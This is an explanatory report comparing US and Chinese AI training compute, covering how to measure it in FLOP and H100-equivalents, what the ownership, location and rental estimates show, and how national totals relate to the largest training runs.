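# Forecasting Whether the United States or China Will Have More Compute for Large AI Training

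## What does it mean for a country to lead in training compute?

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers until their output fits a vast body of examples. The adjusting is done by arithmetic, and each addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run fits one model on many chips over weeks or months, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the biggest run on public record in September 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros), as cited in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training compute of the most notable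 models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

The United States and China hold most of the world's hardware for large AI training runs. The United States also restricts the sale of AI chips, memory, chipmaking tools and remote computing to China through export controls. To judge whether the controls work, or which country will be ahead in 2030 or 2035, we have to compare how much compute each country has. But "more compute" has several meanings, so two people who agree on every fact can still give answers that differ tenfold.

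### From chips to training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to work out the training compute of a run. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of the peak achieved × duration

Manufacturers specify a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of it, a fraction that Epoch AI's *Estimation* calls the utilization rate.

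An H100, Nvidia's dominant AI chip of 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the cluster runs at 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. Halving the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilization or the training time would halve this total. For example, 16-bit numbers are more precise, but the chip processes them at about half the speed, so a developer who used them would get about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the same cluster in ninety days.

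The other method counts the arithmetic that training the model requires. Each connection in the model takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) every time an example passes through. Calculating how to adjust the connection takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per connection per example. A model with 400 billion connections that trains once on 20 trillion examples (word fragments) needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats this formula as a heuristic that can be inaccurate for some architectures. Analysts can use it when a developer publishes the model's size and training data, or use the hardware formula when the developer reveals the cluster and the schedule.

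### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is of little use. Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same total peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

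The H100e unit leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the H20 to show how much memory can matter. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and gave it low arithmetic speed but very fast memory. About 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers a single H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The distortion is smaller for training, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

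Links between chips matter a great deal for training, because thousands of chips must exchange results throughout a run. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China for a year before the October 2023 rules, matched the H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections, yet it still counts as one H100e. As for software, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips, now the largest source of AI computing power in China, may not reflect their performance in practice. If one cluster of 100,000 H100e runs at 40% utilization and another runs at 25%, the first does 1.6 times as much training per day, even though both have the same H100e count.

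In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison, but it covers inference, not training. H100e therefore remains the common unit for comparing training compute. Even with errors of this size, it is good enough to establish an eightfold national lead, but not a lead of 1.3 to 1.

### Owned, located, rented, bought, trained

The simplest meaning of a national lead is that a country's companies own more chips. Epoch AI counts this way, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the AI developer that uses them. Within one country the rule changes nothing: OpenAI rents from Microsoft, and both are American. Across borders it changes a lot. When a Chinese firm rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, those chips count as American. Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in mainland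 China, wherever their chips are, and it leaves out what they rent abroad. (Its estimate of smuggled chips stands in a separate category.)

Pilz and colleagues instead assign each AI supercomputer to the country where it is located. By this count, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in early 2025, and China had 15%. They caution that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many of these systems are available over the cloud.

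Counting compute by who uses it comes closer to measuring what a developer can train on. ChinaTalk adds up four sources for China: chips bought legally from abroad, chips smuggled in, chips made at home, and chips that Chinese firms use remotely. One example of remote use is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. Remote use is the hardest of the four to measure because cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

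All of these are stocks, totals built up over years. Purchases in a single year can look very different, and Epoch AI's *Records* lists quarterly acquisitions separately from cumulative ownership. Chips improve so fast that a country with a modest stock but large current purchases can soon overtake one with a larger stock but smaller purchases.

A country can also lead by having the largest single training run, which is what most people have in mind when they ask who can build the most powerful model. This measure requires a rule for assigning each run to a country. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses the home country of the organization that developed the model, as recorded in Epoch AI's database, so a ByteDance run in Malaysia counts as Chinese. A model that an American and a Chinese organization built together would count as neither "U.S." nor "non-U.S.", because the first category requires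 that the United States be the only country listed and the second requires that it not be listed.

A hypothetical example shows how much these counts can differ. American firms own 10 million H100e, 2 million of them outside the United States. Chinese firms own 1 million, all in China, and rent another 500,000 in Malaysia from an American cloud company. This year American firms bought 5 million and Chinese firms bought 250,000. The leading American developer trains its largest model in the United States on 400,000 H100e. The leading Chinese developer trains its largest model on 200,000 of the rented chips in Malaysia, while the largest run inside China uses 50,000. All the runs have the same length and utilization.

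The table gives the compute ratio (US compute divided by Chinese compute) and its base-10 logarithm, the log ratio.

| Quantity compared (H100e) | United States | China | Compute ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that the country's firms own | 10 million | 1 million | 10 | 1.00 |
| Chips located in the country | 8 million | 1 million | 8 | 0.90 |
| Chips that its firms can use, owned or rented | 9.5 million | 1.5 million | 6.3 | 0.80 |
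| Chips that its firms bought this year | 5 million | 250,000 | 20 | 1.30 |
| Largest run, by the developer's home country | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Largest run, by the location of the chips | 400,000 | 50,000 | 8 | 0.90 |

The American lead is twofold or twentyfold, depending on the measure. The lead is much smaller for the largest training run than for usable chips because the Chinese developer has put 13% of its country's usable compute into one project, compared with only 4% for the American developer.

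Long-distance delays do not seem to rule out the Malaysian run. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, which they have if they sit in the same cluster, but they do not need a fast link to Beijing. ChinaTalk says that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese firms from using remote chips for large-scale training, but a reader's comment under the article disputes this. The commenter thinks China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

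### Why a ratio, and why its logarithm

Suppose the largest American run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese run takes 10^26, a difference of 4 × 10^26. If both countries quadruple their runs every year, the difference after two years is 6.4 × 10^27, sixteen times as large. But China is no further behind by the measures that matter to a forecaster. Its largest run still uses a fifth of the compute of the largest American run, and it still needs the same number of months to reach the level the United States has at that point.

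The ratio of American to Chinese compute treats the two countries unequally, because American leads range from 1 to infinity while Chinese leads fall between 0 and 1. If one forecaster expects a tenfold American lead and another expects a tenfold Chinese lead, their ratios (10 and 0.1) average to about 5, a fivefold American lead. If China's compute is divided by America's instead, the same two forecasts average to a fivefold Chinese lead. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio removes this asymmetry. A tenfold American lead becomes 1, parity becomes 0, and a tenfold Chinese lead becomes −1, so the two forecasts average to parity. The crossover year, when China's compute passes that of the United States, is the year the log ratio falls below zero.

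Logarithms also turn the training-compute formula into a sum, so a forecaster can estimate each part separately and add them up. If an American run uses four times as many chips as a Chinese one, each twice as fast, at the same utilization but for half as long, the log ratio is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.6, a fourfold lead. Epoch AI uses the same method to work out how much each factor has contributed to the growth of training compute. A log ratio can also be converted into time. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a log ratio of 1 is equivalent to about twenty months of growth.

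### Why outsiders can only estimate

Few developers publish the training compute of their largest models, and many do not even name the chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform as of May 2026. China's Zhipu AI was the only notable lab it found whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports have widely said that DeepSeek also trains on Ascend chips, but the company's own documents do not mention it. Data on utilization is even scarcer. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute.

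Estimators therefore work from the limited information that becomes public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It starts from OpenAI's statement that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at that time, then works out which chips Nvidia was selling in the period. This estimate is relatively well supported, because a second method based on spending gives nearly the same answer. For Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the main evidence is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 suggests 42% of OpenAI's capacity instead. These figures are also totals for whole companies, so to estimate the compute used in one training run, an estimator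 must still guess how many of the chips the run used and for how long.

Outside estimates of how much compute a model took to train can be far too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was far less than outside estimates had assumed. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told an article's author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model (Willison,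 2025).

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public evidence, revised his figures in a reply to backslashN. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers. He now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers and about half as much hardware as he had assumed. Nesov also points out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan knows the true numbers, but the statement gives an upper limit only for the typical model, and a comparison between countries depends on the largest one.

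Errors in outsiders' estimates distort the compute ratio only if they are proportionally larger for one country than for the other. For example, if outsiders overestimate American runs threefold but get Chinese runs right, because more Chinese developers publish the size of their models and training data, an apparent sixfold American lead is really twofold. Kaplan also argues, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), that better algorithms have made training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do, so a country could lead in compute by any of these counts and still not have the most capable model.

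## How much AI compute do the United States and China have now?

Estimates of national AI compute put the United States ahead of China by a factor of about five to well over ten. The estimates differ much less when they cover the same chips. The largest remaining unknown is how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Chips by owner

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI first divides the revenue that chip vendors report by average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then allocates those chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

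China's legal purchases are easier to estimate. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so revenue from those models shows roughly how many chips China bought. Epoch AI also assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

Epoch AI reports that, by this count, the five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI says their share had been falling. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total and more than four times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

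Dividing 71 by a little more than 5 gives a compute ratio of about 13. The American lead in ownership must be larger than that, because the 71% covers only the five companies and omits other American owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. If American firms owned every chip that Chinese firms did not, the ratio would be about 18, so the true figure is somewhere between 13 and 18.

Epoch AI's total for China leaves out more than smuggled and rented chips. The data cover only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon), so chips designed by Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese firms are missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also explains that the count includes chips once vendors deliver them, which can be months before they are running in a data center. This has a small effect, inflating the total most for the country buying fastest, currently the United States.

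### Chips by location

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a newer estimate based on where chips end up rather than who owns them. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a ratio of about 7 to 1.

This estimate relies on customs records. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The article puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026 and reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If 18% of the chips supply 10% of the compute, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

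The October figures do not replace the ownership figures, which also credit the United States with chips that its companies run abroad.

An earlier count by location gives the United States a smaller lead. Pilz and colleagues listed individual machines they found through company announcements, web searches and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They included machines that, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, a ratio of 5 to 1, are based on 470 such machines.

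The weakness of this method is its coverage, which the researchers estimate at only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. The ratio would still be accurate if they had missed the same fraction in both countries. But if they found 12% of American capacity and 24% of Chinese capacity, the fivefold American lead in the dataset would be a tenfold lead in reality. If the two percentages were reversed, the real lead would be only 2.5-fold.

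The data for both countries have known gaps. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. For the United States, Pilz and colleagues had limited coverage of Google's own chips, which the company rarely publicizes. This is a large omission because Google owns so much of the world's compute, but Pilz and colleagues still consider the overall distribution broadly representative.

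The ratio also seems to depend on which version of the data one uses. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned tally of 482 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, gives the United States 77.6% of compute and China 10.8%, a ratio of about 7. It deserves less weight than the original study, which found a ratio of 5.

### Compute that Chinese firms can use

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 2.8 million H100e of compute in total, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 come from Chinese chip designers, 460,000 from legal purchases abroad, and 450,000 from smuggling. Remote access to data centers outside China is the largest and least certain part, at just over a million.

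A companion article by Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run the models it has. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and their totals were nearly the same. This is somewhat reassuring, although estimates with such wide error ranges can also agree by luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

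ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, about 14% of a world stock of 20 million. The five large American companies own 71% of that stock, or 14.2 million H100e, which is about 5 times China's total. At the two ends of ChinaTalk's interval for China, the ratio would be 3 or 8.

More recent figures are slightly higher. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), an analysis of American technology controls, estimates that the compute installed in the United States is about six times all the compute available to Chinese firms, before any tightening of enforcement. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the technology analyst Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China.

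### China's official totals

The Chinese government reports national AI compute in exaflops (10^18 FLOP per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that officials at a 2025 industry conference gave a total of 788 exaflops for June of that year. The figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s in that format, half its 8-bit speed, so the Chinese total equaled about 788,000 H100s. Dividing the total by the 8-bit speed instead would understate China's compute by half.

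A later official figure is harder to interpret. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. This is twice the June total and far above the 1,037 exaflops that the market research firm IDC had projected for that date.

The comment does not specify the number format. If the speech referred to 16-bit arithmetic, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, and the five American companies had about nine times as much. If it referred to 8-bit arithmetic, China had the equivalent of 800,000, and the companies had about 18 times as much. The 16-bit reading seems more likely, because officials used that format in June and because ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding chips rented abroad, is 1.8 million.

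### Compute in gigawatts

Some analysts measure compute by the electricity the chips draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and finds that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts, compared with about 5% in H100e. China's share is higher in gigawatts because Chinese firms' chips do less arithmetic per watt.

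Those two percentages imply that Chinese firms' chips draw roughly two and a half times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. The American lead therefore falls from a factor of about 13 in computing speed to a factor of between 5 and 6 in power. Europe 2031 attributes the difference to less efficient Chinese hardware. Nvidia's H20 probably contributes too, because its arithmetic speed is low.

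The forecast uses gigawatts partly because they are useful to people who plan electricity grids, but they overstate China's training compute relative to that of the United States. Gigawatt figures are also easy to mix up. Epoch AI counts only the rated power of the chips, while a whole data center draws roughly twice as much, so comparing American data centers with Chinese chips would mistakenly double the American lead.

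### Reconciling the estimates

In the ownership data, the five American companies own 14.2 million H100e and Chinese companies own about 1.1 million, a thirteenfold lead. Adding the missing Chinese compute one piece at a time explains most of the difference between this and a fivefold lead.

The first large adjustment is for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which raises the Chinese total to nearly 1.8 million and lowers the US-to-China ratio to 8. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the ratio could be as high as 10 or as low as 5.

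The true amount may be above the median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million at the same efficiency. However, the 1.5-gigawatt figure dates from a year later than the median estimate, and some of those chips may have arrived in 2026.

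ChinaTalk's figures for Chinese chip designers other than Huawei add up to about 200,000 H100e. Including them brings the Chinese total to just under 2 million and the ratio to about 7, which is also the ratio Epoch AI obtained from customs records. The match may be partly a coincidence, because one count is by owner and the other by location, but a count based on trade data could well include some smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

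Finally, adding the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent would raise China's total to 3 million and reduce the ratio to a little under 5. If they rent those chips from the five American companies, American developers can't use them, and the ratio drops slightly further.

Older chips matter much less. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first export controls in October 2022, but these equal only 62,000 H100e, about 2% of its estimate of China's total. Leaving them out, or counting those that have since broken down, causes a small error compared with the uncertainty about smuggling.

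The date of the global total matters more, because the world's stock of chips grows so fast. When Epoch AI first released its sales data in January 2026, the total was just over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A few months later, ChinaTalk used a total of 20 million. Dividing its estimate for China by the January total would raise China's share from 14% to 19%.

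The table lists the main ratios. Where a source gives only a Chinese total, we use the 14.2 million H100e of the five large companies as the American total, which makes the ratio somewhat too low.

| Quantity compared | Source | Date of data | Compute ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, without smuggled or rented ones | Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 13–18 | 1.11–1.26 |
| Chips owned, with smuggled ones | Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 8 (range 5–10) | 0.90 |
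| Chips by the country where they ended up | Epoch AI | 2022 to 2026 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Known AI supercomputers by location | Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Official Chinese total, if in 16-bit arithmetic | Comment on ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Chips that Chinese firms own, rent or have smuggled | ChinaTalk | Early 2026 | 5 (range 3–8) | 0.70 |
| Compute installed in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms | Rhodium Group | Late 2026 | 6 | 0.78 |
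| Power draw of chips owned | Europe 2031 | Early 2026 | 5–6 | 0.70–0.78 |

The sevenfold estimate is probably the best guide to how much training each country could do on its own soil, because it has broad coverage and measures compute by speed. A ratio of five or six is closer for what Chinese companies could train if they used every chip they can access.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

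The common claim that the United States has ten times as much compute as China does not seem to come from any single measurement. At least three versions of it circulated in 2025, each about a different quantity.

The broadest claim is in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a widely read blog post, which says the United States has a tenfold and growing lead in total FLOPs. The post cites no source beside the number, and according to a footnote, this part came mostly from personal conversations.

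The same post also reports a tenfold figure with a clearer origin. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that during 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Both figures cover only the chips added that year, not each country's total.

The third version concerns large clusters. Tao writes that, according to the research organization RAND, the American advantage in high-performance GPU clusters could be as much as tenfold, but does not name the RAND publication. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary republished that May, makes the general point that the United States has an advantage in total compute capacity, "owning far more, and more advanced, AI chips." Tao also quotes Epoch AI's shares of about 70% and 15%, which put the overall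 gap at about fivefold. Both figures could be correct, because the tenfold one covers only high-performance clusters.

The tenfold figure is too low for the end of 2026 for chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made domestically, since that ratio was already at least 13 a year earlier. It may have been about right when the blog post appeared, because the Chinese share was higher then and the American companies' share was lower. If smuggled chips are included, tenfold is at the top of the plausible range for the end of 2025, and is right only if smuggling was near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Tenfold is too high for all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

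These ratios may also have changed during 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock has grown at the same rate, it went from 20 million H100e to about 50 million in 2026, and 60% of existing AI compute is less than a year old. The United States received 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. Unless China's share of the new chips also rose, the United States now hosts somewhat more than seven times as much AI compute as China.

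## How does a country's total compute relate to its largest training run?

A country trains its largest model on only a small part of its compute. Rival companies divide the national total among themselves, and each of them uses most of its share to serve customers and run experiments. To get from a national total to a largest run, we multiply by a fraction at each step:

largest run = national compute × concentration share × fraction of the leader's compute that goes to the run × utilization × duration

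The concentration share is the fraction of a country's AI compute that its leading developer can put into one project. Dividing the American equation by the Chinese one gives the compute ratio for largest runs:

ratio of largest runs = national compute ratio × ratio of concentration shares × ratio of run fractions × ratio of utilizations × ratio of durations

A country with a fifth of its rival's compute can match the rival's largest training run by using five times as large a share of its own compute for a single run, if other factors are equal.

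### A fivefold gap that shrinks to twofold

*Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies this reasoning to a Chinese national project. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%, and predicts that these shares will hold through 2027. In the group's scenario, China starts merging its companies' compute in 2026 and gathers 10% of the world total in one project. American compute remains split among companies, but the leading American company has 15–20% of the world total.

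China's concentration share is then 10/15, or 67%, while the American share is between 15/75 (20%) and 20/75 (27%). The American project has between 1.5 times (5 × 20/67) and 2 times (5 × 27/67) as much compute as the Chinese one. The log ratio falls from 0.70 to between 0.18 and 0.30.

AI Futures Project considers this generous to China, because it assumes that export controls are weakly enforced and that China pools almost all of its compute within about a year. Without pooling, the gap between the two countries' leading developers can be wider than the gap in national compute. The essay estimates that Google has about 15% of world compute and DeepSeek has barely 1%.

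The calculation compares the compute available to each project and omits the last three factors in the formula, so the "at most twofold" limit in this scenario doesn't apply to the training runs themselves. If the Chinese run achieved 30% utilization and the American one 40%, the American run would have 2 to 2.7 times as much compute. But a Chinese national project with no customers to serve might devote twice as large a fraction of its chips to the run as the American project did. At equal utilization, China would then be level or slightly ahead.

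### How concentrated is American compute?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Part of the uncertainty is about how many of the 20 million H100e sold by then were already running. The number is about 16 million if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six.

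The table combines those two totals with the later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
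| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it, but Google sends roughly half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the ads and posts people see.

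No single American lab had clearly reached 15–20% by the end of 2025, but that figure was a forecast for 2026–27. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise from 10–15% to 13–20% by the end of 2026 and 18–27% a year later. American labs are also renting compute from one another. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI.

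### Has China pooled its compute?

There is no public sign that China has combined its companies' compute. Chinese companies are still building separate clusters and competing for money and customers. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Telecom had opened a data center in Guangdong with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. DeepSeek is building its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026).

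A project on the scenario's scale would be hard to keep secret. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use 2.8 million H100e. Two thirds of that is 1.9 million, or 23 times the capacity of Huawei's large Horinger data center.

Few estimates exist for individual Chinese developers, but Epoch AI (2026) believes that the five American labs in the table each had more compute than any other developer in 2025–26, which gives a rough upper limit. If that is right, the Chinese developer with the most compute had less than SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e, which is 22% of ChinaTalk's total, and OpenAI had at least 2.8 times as much as that developer. Smaller Chinese labs are much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

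Newer data barely change the result of the worked case, because they lower both leading projects' shares of world compute by similar proportions. If China hosts about 10% of world compute instead of 15%, pooling two thirds of it gives a project with 6.7%. OpenAI has 10–15%, so the United States would lead by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

### How much of a developer's compute goes into one run?

Most of a country's compute goes to uses other than its largest training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. They put the share for final training runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu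 AI (now Z.ai), based on stock-market filings and published model details.

In theory, a developer that is behind should use a higher fraction of its research compute for final training runs, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If MiniMax's fraction were typical of China and OpenAI's of the United States, a tenfold gap in research compute would become about a fourfold gap in final runs. With Z.ai's fraction, the gap would be about eightfold. MiniMax's fraction also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Excluding Hailuo, it is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Three companies are too few to establish that Chinese developers use a higher fraction than American ones.

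These are fractions of spending. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual FLOP is probably higher.

Serving users takes another large part of a company's compute. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's total, spread over several models.

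The leading developers could evidently train much larger models than they do. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP in total. The size of a country's largest run therefore depends partly on what its developers think is worth training, so doubling national compute would not necessarily double the size of that run.

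### The largest data centers

A training run needs fast links among all its chips, so a very large run is simplest to do at a single site. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, held the record with 1.475 million H100e. Epoch AI counted 1.019 million at a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI.

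Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of Colossus 2, which matches the 1.112 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave for the American site in August. Colossus 2 has grown since, so the figure for late November is 5.5%, meaning the American site had about 18 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will raise the Chinese site to 104,000 H100e in late December, and that one more will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100e, 26 times as many, if both projections hold.

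Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, cost an estimated $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100e, more than twice the $32,000 per H100e implied by the August estimate for Colossus 2.

Estimates of Chinese sites can change a lot. Epoch AI infers Horinger's capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. In June 2026 it listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e, but by mid-July Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave 32,000, supplied by Nvidia H20 chips. Even if Horinger were four times as large as Epoch AI estimates, Colossus 2 would still be more than four times as large.

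The gap may be much smaller for sites that Chinese developers can rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated that the DayOne Nusajaya data center in Johor, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100e in April 2026 and would have 490,000 by October, a third of Colossus 2's later capacity. Its user is not publicly known. A Chinese developer that rented the whole site would have six times as much compute in one place as Horinger offers.

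### The largest known runs

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The best recent estimates for Chinese models are far lower. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the initial training of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Grok 4 estimate is about 21 times as large, which is a base-10 log ratio of 1.3.

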